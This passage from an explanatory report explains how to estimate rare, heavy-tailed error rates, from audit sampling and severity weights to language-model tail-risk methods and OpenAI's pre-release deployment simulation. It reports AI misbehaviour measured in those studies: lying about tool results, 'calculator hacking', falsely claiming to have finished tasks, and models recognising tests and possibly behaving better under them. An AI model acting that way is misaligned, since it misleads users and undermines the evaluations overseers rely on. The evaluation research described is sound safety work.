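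The average harm in a sample usually falls below the true mean because much of that mean comes from errors too rare to appear in most samples. When one does appear, the sample average overshoots, often by a lot. Taleb notes that in the distribution behind the "80/20" rule, where a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total, 92% of observations lie below the mean. He also calculates how many observations it takes to make an average as stable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. For one-sided heavy-tailed distributions, it takes 737 observations at a tail index of 1.5, about 1.9 million at 1.25 and about 190 trillion at 1.125.

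He recommends estimating the tail index first and calculating the mean from it. For a Pareto distribution with a known minimum, auditors can divide each error's harm by that minimum, take the logarithms, average them, and divide 1 by the average. This uses ordinary errors to infer how often extreme ones occur, and it usually works better than averaging the harm directly. But when the index is close to 1, a small mistake in it changes the calculated mean a lot. With 1,000 errors and a true index of 1.1, a 95% interval for the index would run from about 1.03 to 1.17, which corresponds to means from about 3,200 down to 700. With the ten errors in an ordinary sample of 1,000 decisions, the interval would extend well below 1, where the mean is infinite.

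### How far the evidence for heavy tails goes

Statisticians have argued with Taleb mainly over how far he pushes these ideas. *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, a page in the University of St Andrews' MacTutor archive, excerpts several replies to his earlier popular book published in *The American Statistician* in 2007. Lund agreed that extremes often matter more than averages but called Taleb "reckless at times". Brown, a friend, thought him "maybe 20 percent wrong" and said this led him to overstate his case on central questions of statistical practice. The journal's editors, Westfall and Hilbe, complained that he had judged all statisticians by a few. Taleb replied that he criticised statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances.

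Estimating average harm from a small sample is one of those circumstances, and Taleb's argument has fared better there. Michael Edesess, who reviewed the technical book for Advisor Perspectives (2024), doubts Taleb's investment theory but agrees with him about sample averages. Edesess gives the example of a bet on 40 coin tosses with a true average payout of $69.67. The average among 500 bettors could be anywhere from $21 to $237, and it would take about 10 million bettors to get reliably close to the true figure.

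Whether a particular kind of harm has such a heavy tail is an empirical question. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of the tail index from many fields. For banks' operational losses, the estimates range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight are below 1, but only two clearly so. Estimates for losses from cyber incidents are between 0.6 and 0.7, and one for the size of detected corporate frauds is 0.65. All these estimates are based on sums of money, mostly large enough for someone to have recorded them, so they are only suggestive evidence about the harm an automated benefit or medical decision can do.

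Insurers are watching for the same pattern in AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest single-incident losses appear to be growing. It warns that rare, severe events could account for most expected losses if developers do little to control them. This warning is a forecast, and the paper does not estimate a tail index for AI losses.

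Wang (2026) provides more direct evidence in *ERRORQUAKE*, which tested 21 openly available language models on 10,000 factual questions each. Other AI models graded every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%. In the upper part of the scale, however, each additional point of severity made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral but only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. A user who compared only the error rates would have thought the two models equally risky.

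The AI graders agreed with one another only moderately. Three human experts also graded 519 of the answers, and their grades ranked the models' tails in much the same order. Wang's scale stops at 4, so it cannot show how harm is distributed above that. A pure power law (the Pareto shape) was not the best fit for any model. Wang also tried to predict each model's serious errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for only four models and was too low for the other 17. Auditors who try to infer the rate of catastrophic errors from the pattern of ordinary ones are likely to have similar trouble, especially if the catastrophic errors occur in harder cases.

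### If harm has an upper limit

Critics of infinite-mean models can reply that real harm is always finite. An agency can't pay out more money than exists, and no error can kill more people than are alive. Harm with an upper limit has a finite mean and variance, so a large enough random sample will measure its average. Cirillo and Taleb concede this in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), where they call the mean of epidemic deaths only "apparently" infinite.

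The agency's two-level example limits harm to 1,000,000 units per error and still requires 7.9 million draws. An upper limit guarantees that the average exists, but it helps an auditor only when the sample contains enough cases near the limit.

The upper limit on harm also affects the average, and it is hard to estimate from ordinary data. Suppose harm per error follows a Pareto distribution that starts at 100 units, has a tail index of 0.9 and stops at a fixed maximum. The average error does about 1,360 units of harm if the maximum is 1 million units, and about 3,600 if it is 1 billion. Even with the higher maximum, only about one error in 4,000 exceeds 1 million units, so auditors with a few hundred errors to study could not tell the two cases apart.

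Taleb and Cirillo use the upper limit directly in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015). They transform the data so that the limit moves to infinity while values far below it hardly change. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the transformed data, then convert it back to calculate what they call the shadow mean. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they applied this method to deaths in armed conflicts and found a shadow mean up to almost three times the average death toll of the recorded conflicts.

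Álvaro Corral objects that the choice of transformation is arbitrary. In *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), he kept Cirillo and Taleb's tail index for epidemics and changed only the assumption about what happens near the upper limit. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, the estimated average ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million deaths. Analysts cannot tell from the recorded epidemics which assumption is right, because none came close enough to the limit. Corral concludes that calculating the average is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk.

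Corral's *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) also questions whether epidemics follow a power law at all, because a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean and variance, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. But when Corral simulated 72 epidemics from the log-normal distribution, the largest one dominated the total about as much as the Black Death does in the real data. Edesess and Taleb disagree about whether a log-normal distribution counts as fat-tailed only when its variance is high, but in either case the average of a modest sample is a poor estimate of the true mean.

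The argument over shadow means is about whether a better model can make the estimate of average harm reliable. Under Corral's advice, the agency would report catastrophic errors separately, with their own upper limit, instead of including them in an average.

### Where the weights come from

All these calculations require a number for the harm each error does. Many organisations grade errors by severity, but often without attaching numbers to the grades. For example, the index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) has nine categories, A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error. Categories B to D cover errors that did no harm, whether or not they reached the patient. Categories E to H range from temporary harm that required treatment to errors that made life support necessary. Category I covers errors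 that may have contributed to or caused a death.

The letters only rank outcomes, so an average of two Bs and an I has no meaning until someone decides how much worse I is than B. The index also grades what happened to the patient, so the same tenfold overdose is a B if a nurse intercepts it and an I if it kills someone. An audit that grades only outcomes can therefore give a low score to a mistake that was harmless by luck.

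Some severity scales assign numbers by assuming that the steps between levels are equal. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) uses an AI model to grade mistakes in text that software has read from images, with five levels worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In one line of 35 characters, six mistakes gave an unweighted error rate of 17.1% but a weighted rate of 5.4%, because most of them were easy for a reader to notice and repair. On such a scale, the worst mistake counts only as much as four of the mildest mistakes with a nonzero weight, so it would be a poor way to compare a death with a late payment.

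Translation reviewers use steeper weights. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, they grade each error in a text by severity and add up the weights. *LQM* (2026) uses 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The European Parliament's translation service, in *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), uses 50, 150 and 1,500, so a major error counts as three minor ones and a critical error as 30 minor ones.

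Researchers may choose error weights for reasons that have little to do with harm. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it ranked translation systems consistently while still telling them apart. That suits comparing systems, but a weight that keeps rankings stable may do so by limiting the influence of rare, severe errors. They also dropped the "critical" grade because they expected reviewers' judgements of it to be highly subjective. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights and found that the stability of the rankings depended on the set.

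Averages can also hide a critical error among good work. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) scored AI translations of the ancient physician Galen in two ways. The first used only the overall score, and the second also failed any translation with a critical error. Six translations of one text scored between 87 and 94, passing under the first method but failing under the second.

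Critics of weighting argue that the weights are value judgements presented as measurements. An audit can't show how many late payments are as bad as one wrongful prosecution. The difficulty grows when errors do different kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses an MIT dataset that rates about 1,500 AI incidents for severity on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and civil rights. The ratings only rank severity within each kind. To combine them into one score, someone would have to decide how much loss of privacy is as bad as a broken leg.

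The objection is correct, but it also applies to the plain error rate. An auditor who counts every error once gives a wrongful prosecution the same weight as a payment that is £20 short. Few people would defend that weighting if an agency had to state it openly. The choice of weights affects both what the average measures and how many reviews are needed to estimate it, as the standard formula shows for the agency.

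| Weight of a catastrophic error (ordinary error = 1) | Share of total harm from catastrophic errors | Reviews needed to estimate average harm to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9,500 |
| 25 | 2.4% | 15,000 |
| 100 | 9% | 87,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2.4 million |
| 10,000 | 91% | 7.9 million |

If the agency borrowed the translators' ratio of 25 to 1, about 15,000 reviews would be enough. The audit would be affordable only because the agency had counted a death as equal to 25 late payments. People can reasonably disagree about whether the right ratio is 1,000 or 10,000, but either would require millions of reviews. The agency can publish its weights, the results under several alternatives and the number of errors found in each category, so that readers who reject its weights can apply their own.

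### Sampling by money value

Financial auditors can often avoid much of this difficulty by giving large payments a greater chance of selection. The method goes back to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented it to statisticians in 1963. According to the National Research Council report, Stringer and Frederick Stephan of Princeton wanted a procedure that gave a reasonable limit on the total error even when a sample contained no errors.

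In monetary unit sampling, the auditor samples individual pounds rather than payments. For example, to make 1,000 selections from a ledger of 100,000 payments totalling £100 million, the auditor lines up the payments, picks a random starting point within the first £100,000 and selects every 100,000th pound from there. A reviewer checks each payment that contains a selected pound. A £100 payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of review, a £50,000 payment has an even chance, and any payment of £100,000 or more is certain to be reviewed.

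For each selected pound, the reviewer records the share of the payment that was wrong, which accountants call the taint. If a £500 payment should have been £400, its taint is 0.2. Multiplying the average taint by the ledger total gives an estimate of the total overpayment, so an average of 0.02 would imply £2 million.

The advantage of choosing payments in proportion to their value is clearest when reviewers find no errors. Suppose a ledger contains 100,000 payments worth £100 million in total, the largest of which is £1 million. After 1,000 clean reviews of payments chosen with equal probability, the auditor can conclude only that up to 0.3% of payments, or 300, may be wrong. If each could be wrong by £1 million, the upper limit on the total error is £300 million, three times the value of the ledger. After 1,000 clean reviews of payments chosen in proportion to their value, up to 0.3% of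 the money may be wrong, so the upper limit is £300,000.

The method works because the ledger lists the amount of every payment before anyone reviews it, and a payment cannot be overstated by more than that amount. It works poorly for understated amounts. A £10 payment that should have been £500 is unlikely to be selected, and a claim that the agency wrongly refused cannot be selected, because its recorded payment is zero. The National Research Council report says auditors should examine zero entries separately.

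An agency's decision log seldom includes anything comparable for other kinds of harm. A missing £40 may be a nuisance to one claimant and lead to another's eviction, and the agency may not find out which until months later. Some decisions are clearly riskier from the start, since one that authorises a prosecution can do more damage than one that changes a payment date. The agency can review more of the riskier decisions, but it still has to foresee which decisions could lead to catastrophic harm.

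## Controlled tests where the true rate of a rare error is known

An agency that audits a sample of its decisions never finds out how accurate its estimate of the error rate was, because nobody has reviewed the rest. Researchers can check such an estimate if they have a complete set of records with every error already identified, by drawing thousands of samples and comparing each result with the true rate. They can also check one using a system they can run as often as they like, such as a language model, by counting its failures over a very large number of runs. Accountants were using complete records in this way decades before anyone tried to measure rare failures in language models.

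### Repeated samples from real ledgers

In *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations*, Neter and Loebbecke (1975) drew repeated samples from real accounting records that contained few errors. Tests like theirs measure coverage, the share of samples whose confidence interval contains the true value.

When a ledger has few errors, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true error rate much less than 95% of the time, because the formula fails whenever a sample contains no errors. If 1% of the entries are wrong and an auditor checks 100 of them, about 37% of samples will contain no errors, so the interval can contain the true rate at most about 63% of the time.

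The mistakes also tend to understate the error rate. According to *Better Estimates of Confidence Intervals for Very Low Error Rate Population* (1966), both ends of the usual confidence interval are too low when errors are very rare, so it can make the auditor too optimistic about the records.

Statisticians have since proposed many replacements, most of them upper limits on the total error. In *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, Swinamer (1996) compared the reliability and efficiency of several of them on real and simulated ledgers. A 95% limit is reliable if it exceeds the true error in 95% of samples, and efficient if it is no higher than it needs to be. An extremely high limit would always be reliable, but it would make auditors do extra work on accounts that were in good order.

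A Bayesian method called the multinomial-Dirichlet bound was the most reliable across a variety of ledgers. Two other Bayesian limits were reliable and more efficient, but only for particular kinds of ledger. The best method therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, which is part of what auditors are trying to find out.

### Forecasts based on near misses

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may answer the same query safely 999 times and harmfully once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a particular bad output the query's elicitation probability.

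An ordinary safety test runs each query once and records a pass or a fail. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 nearly always passes, so the test cannot distinguish it from one that never fails. If researchers measure the probability itself, they know how likely each passing query was to fail. They can then learn much more from a test with no failures than they could from the rule of three, which treats every pass the same.

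Jones and colleagues wanted to use a small test to predict the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries. They relied on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The researchers assumed one of these, the Gumbel shape, and converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

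ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p. If the tail has the Gumbel shape, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, at least for high scores:

ln S = aψ + b.

The researchers estimated a and b from the ten highest test scores and extended the line. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solved for ψ.

Suppose the elicitation probability is about 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻³ for the worst of 1,000. If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three-quarters. The forecast is then 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.69, or about 1 in 49, for the worst of 100,000.

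To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for information a model should refuse to give. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating thousands of answers. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and repeated this for four models. They also measured the larger sets, so they could check every forecast.

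Misuse forecasts made from 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. These forecasts used the Gumbel method, which fits only the top ten queries in the test. In forecasts of the worst query, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous because they give false reassurance. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the Gumbel method overestimated the risk more often than not.

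Jones and colleagues tested three kinds of forecast. The table converts the forecasts' average errors into factors, so "20-fold" means a typical forecast was 20 times too high or too low. The last two rows show forecasts made from 1,000 queries.

| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
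| Chance of at least one bad output across all queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

Even the better method made large errors. Its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was 50-fold, so some must have been wrong by factors of thousands. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so those misses involved very small probabilities.

The log-normal method was the least accurate at estimating the share of dangerous queries, and its typical error rose with more data, from about 2,000-fold with 100 queries to 11,000-fold with 1,000. Ordinary queries dominate the fit, and a moderate error in the tail becomes enormous when the method estimates how many queries exceed a high threshold. Wang had similar trouble when predicting language models' serious errors on hard questions from their errors on easy ones.

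The chance of at least one bad output is the detection probability from the agency example, except that each query has its own failure rate:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one error across many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one, because many small risks add up.

One specified answer poorly represents all the harmful answers a model could give. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead generated 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted every answer that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of how often the worst query would produce such an answer were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed 50%.

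The method assumes that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They warn that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test, and that a small test may miss the extreme tail entirely. The ten highest scores cannot reflect a dangerous kind of query that is missing from the test.

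### Sampling where failures are common

Researchers can also estimate a rare failure rate with importance sampling, in which they make the failure common, measure its rate and correct for the change.

Suppose a system gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 runs, and researchers build an altered version that gives it once in 10. The bad answer is 1,000 times more likely in the altered version, so the researchers count each occurrence as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 1,000 runs of the altered version, they expect 100 bad answers, which count as 0.1 failures. Dividing 0.1 by 1,000 runs gives 1 in 10,000, the original system's true rate.

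The margin of error is about 19% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million runs to match that margin. A sample of 1,000 plain runs would contain no bad answer 90% of the time.

In general, if the altered version produces k answers x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

(1/k) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k)p(x_k)/q(x_k)],

where h is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other, p is the answer's probability in the original system and q is its probability in the altered one. Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every word they produce, so researchers with full access to both versions can calculate p and q exactly. Monetary unit sampling works on the same principle, since it selects large payments more often and corrects for that in the estimate.

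*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary tests can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When each model answered each request once, four of the five gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to every request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 18% for the safest model and 99.5% for the least safe. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had tied at 1.6% on single answers, but reached 74% and 64% after 10,000 answers.

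Angell and colleagues then built altered versions of the models that were more likely to give harmful answers, and used importance sampling to estimate how often the original models gave them. The estimates matched the direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct count of 10,000 answers finds one failure on average, which is too few to confirm an estimate precisely. The comparison also left out requests for which the direct count found no failures. Another AI model classified which answers were harmful, so its mistakes affect both the estimates and the counts used to check them.

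Small changes in wording made a large difference. An AI model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, and the new wordings were not designed to trick the target models. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

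### Failures that the altered system rarely produces

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates when a failure takes several forms. Suppose the original system has two kinds of bad answer, A and B, and produces each once in 20,000 runs. The altered version produces A once in 10 runs, but B is still as rare. Each A now has a weight of 1/2,000, and each B has a weight of 1.

In 1,000 runs of the altered version, the researchers see about 100 As, which together correctly add 1 in 20,000 to the estimate. About 95% of the time they see no B, and the estimate is half the true rate. When a B does appear, it alone adds 1 in 1,000, which makes the estimate more than ten times the true rate. As with the agency's average harm, the estimate is correct on average but wrong in almost every sample.

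Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, faced this problem when they trained a language model to avoid certain security mistakes in computer code and tried to measure how often it still made them. They created a series of altered versions of the model in which a mistake became steadily more common. They chose one version using a scan that required no human or automatic marking, then marked 1,024 of its answers.

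From those answers they calculated the failure rate and how fast it changed from one version to the next, then extended that trend back to the original model. Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of a separate direct count. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can require hundreds of thousands of answers.

The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same answers. It worked well for short pieces of code, in which each mistake took a single form. Longer pieces could fail in several ways, and the altered model did not always reproduce the failures that mattered. In one case, importance sampling estimated the failure rate at about 1/75 of the direct count, with a 95% interval from about 1/120 to 1/50. The interval was narrow because the sample contained none of the failures that the altered model missed. In another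 case, the estimate was 11 times too high.

Extending the trend avoided the largest of these misses, although one of its estimates was an eighth of the direct count and another was five times too high. The method relies on the failure rate changing smoothly between the altered model and the original. Reichherzer and colleagues could explain the failures of importance sampling only by checking which failing programs from the direct count also appeared in the altered model's answers. Auditors who need an estimate have no direct count, so they would find it hard to know which method to trust.

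### Keeping the original system

Researchers can also leave the system unchanged and sample more from runs that seem headed for failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) started many answers at once and paused them at regular points. They grouped the unfinished answers by how likely each seemed to end badly, then copied some from the rarer groups and dropped some from the crowded ones. Each answer carried a weight, and they kept each group's total weight the same so that the copying did not bias the estimate.

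In the researchers' main test, a small model wrote toxic stories about once in 80,000 attempts. They measured this rate from about a million direct samples, which contained around 13 such stories. The best version of the method listed for this test was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Two versions were less efficient than plain sampling, including one that grouped the unfinished answers at random. The best version's average over 40 runs was within 5% of the direct count, but the individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself, so a single run could easily have been misleading.

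The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues collected samples using a strict definition of toxicity, then relaxed it so that about six and a half times as many stories counted as toxic. When they reused the old samples, two methods that steer a model towards a particular failure underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because samples aimed at one kind of failure contain too few of the cases that a broader definition adds. The best versions of their own method were within about 2%.

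For still rarer events, researchers can divide the problem into stages. An event that happens once in a million runs might be the last of six steps, each reached in a tenth of the cases that reached the previous one. A thousand runs can measure a one-in-ten probability fairly well, and multiplying the six results gives one in a million.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used stages like these to estimate how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular word or word fragment. They could check their estimates against unusually good figures, because earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs. They chose outputs with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, though even that many runs contain only about four examples of an event that happens once in a billion.

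Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs, so it estimated their rate as zero. An older method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. The staged method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. It generally did better than the older method when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic errors might reasonably prefer that bias, since a false estimate of zero could lead them to stop looking.

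Staged sampling can also work without access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how often models produce extremely long outputs in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, exceeded 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on about 1 in 3,000 prompts. This took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would have found one such output on average.

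But those prompts were artificial strings of tokens that Eshra and colleagues generated with a separate model. Using a different model to generate them changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. The rates are useful for comparing systems on the same prompts, but not for estimating how often real users encounter the failure. The rates agreed with direct sampling in the four configurations the researchers checked, but failures were more common in those configurations.

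### Why an archive of decisions is different

All the language model tests require a system that researchers can rerun. An agency can rerun old cases if it has kept the software and the original inputs, much as OpenAI replays real conversations to test new models. But many decision systems always give the same answer to the same input, so every case has an elicitation probability of either 0 or 1, and repeating it reveals no near misses.

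Some systems score each claim and refuse any that score above a threshold. A score's distance from the threshold might show which decisions were close to going the other way, but this would help only with errors caused by a slightly wrong score. If the software has merged two claimants' records, the score may be far from the threshold and the decision may still be disastrous.

The researchers also defined each failure in advance, precisely enough for a computer to recognise it. Angell and colleagues' direct counts required about 3.1 million judgements for each model, which would take human reviewers more than 520,000 hours at ten minutes each. A wrongful prosecution is much harder to recognise than a forbidden answer, because the evidence that it was wrong may be outside the case file or emerge years later. Rerunning the software can reproduce the decision but not its consequences for the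 person.

An agency cannot make wrongful prosecutions more common in its archive to measure them. It can only choose which existing files to open. It can give some files a higher chance of selection and correct for that as importance sampling does, as long as every file's chance is known and above zero. The errors nobody expected are likely to be in the files with the lowest chance. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a single error found there will add 10,000 errors to the estimated total, but most samples will contain none.

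## What sampling programmes in deployed systems can and cannot see

Two technology companies and one US state have published enough about their checks on automated systems to show roughly how rare an error each could find. Some of their samples are hundreds of times larger than the agency's 1,000 reviews. In the fourth case, driverless cars, the operator learns of every serious crash but still has too little data on the worst ones.

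### Replaying conversations before a model's release

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave once it is released. The company takes real conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply in each and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to invented web search results. The share of replies that contain each kind is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

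The uniform sample that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who have not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If a failure occurs only in the excluded conversations, a larger sample drawn the same way will not find it.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. Human reviewers spending ten minutes on each conversation would need more than 200,000 hours. An AI grader makes it practical to review a sample of this size, although its false alarms can outnumber the true cases when a behaviour is very rare.

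For behaviours common enough to measure, the forecasts were fairly good. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts" on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. These prompts are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

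For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases a safety team most needs to know about.

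The table gives some of the results, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does sums with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The true rate was 21 times the predicted one, whereas reusing the GPT-5.2 rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI can probably fix much of this,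 but the researchers could identify the cause only by comparing the simulation with real GPT-5.4 traffic, which did not exist before the release.

The forecast for extremist content would be imprecise even if the simulation were perfect, because a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 conversations amounts to only two or three cases.

### The rarest failure that the simulation can find

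OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The agency's catastrophic errors, at 1 in 100,000, are twice as common, so a sample of 200,000 would have an 86% chance of including at least one.

That limit applies to behaviours OpenAI already knows about and has told its grader to look for. The company can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at higher rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 replies. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted no more than a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times, which gave a threshold of about 1 in 35,000 replies. A new failure that occurred once in 100,000 replies would appear seven times on average and have only a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times.

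The assumption that ten appearances are enough has had little testing. Williams and colleagues knew of only one new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 introduced. Their audit would have found it before that model's release, but they call this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common.

They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of a million conversations contains at least one is

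1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations on average, OpenAI would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A service that handled a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures.

OpenAI says it still needs targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for failures this rare. Such tests can produce a failure that ordinary users would almost never encounter, but they do not measure how often it will happen, and they can miss changes in real use. For example, none of the four models produced extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, yet the rate in real conversations rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

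Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better in tests as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Simulations are therefore less likely to produce artificially good behaviour, even though they find fewer rare failures.

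Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They warn that even this would not be enough if a new model had abilities that the old conversations never called on.

Systems that act on a user's behalf are harder to replay. An AI agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in one session, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees and had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. If a failure never appeared in a sample of that size, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 40,000 sessions.

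### The same test with public conversations

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random, had five OpenAI models rewrite the final replies, and checked the new replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

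One case in a sample of that size is a rate of 0.001%, the same rate as the agency's catastrophic errors. But a behaviour has to occur about three times as often, or in 1 in 33,000 cases, for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were accurate enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones.

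It worked much less well for newer uses of AI. Sheahan and Carroll identified six behaviours that mostly concern agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A larger sample of such conversations would give a more precise estimate of how models behave in short chats, but little information about how they handle long tasks.

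### Meta's estimates of what people see

Meta's main measure of forbidden content on Facebook and Instagram is prevalence, the share of all content views that show something against its rules. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, reviewers label a random sample of views to estimate this share. Sometimes two people check the same view, and a third decides if they disagree. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, such as in Groups.

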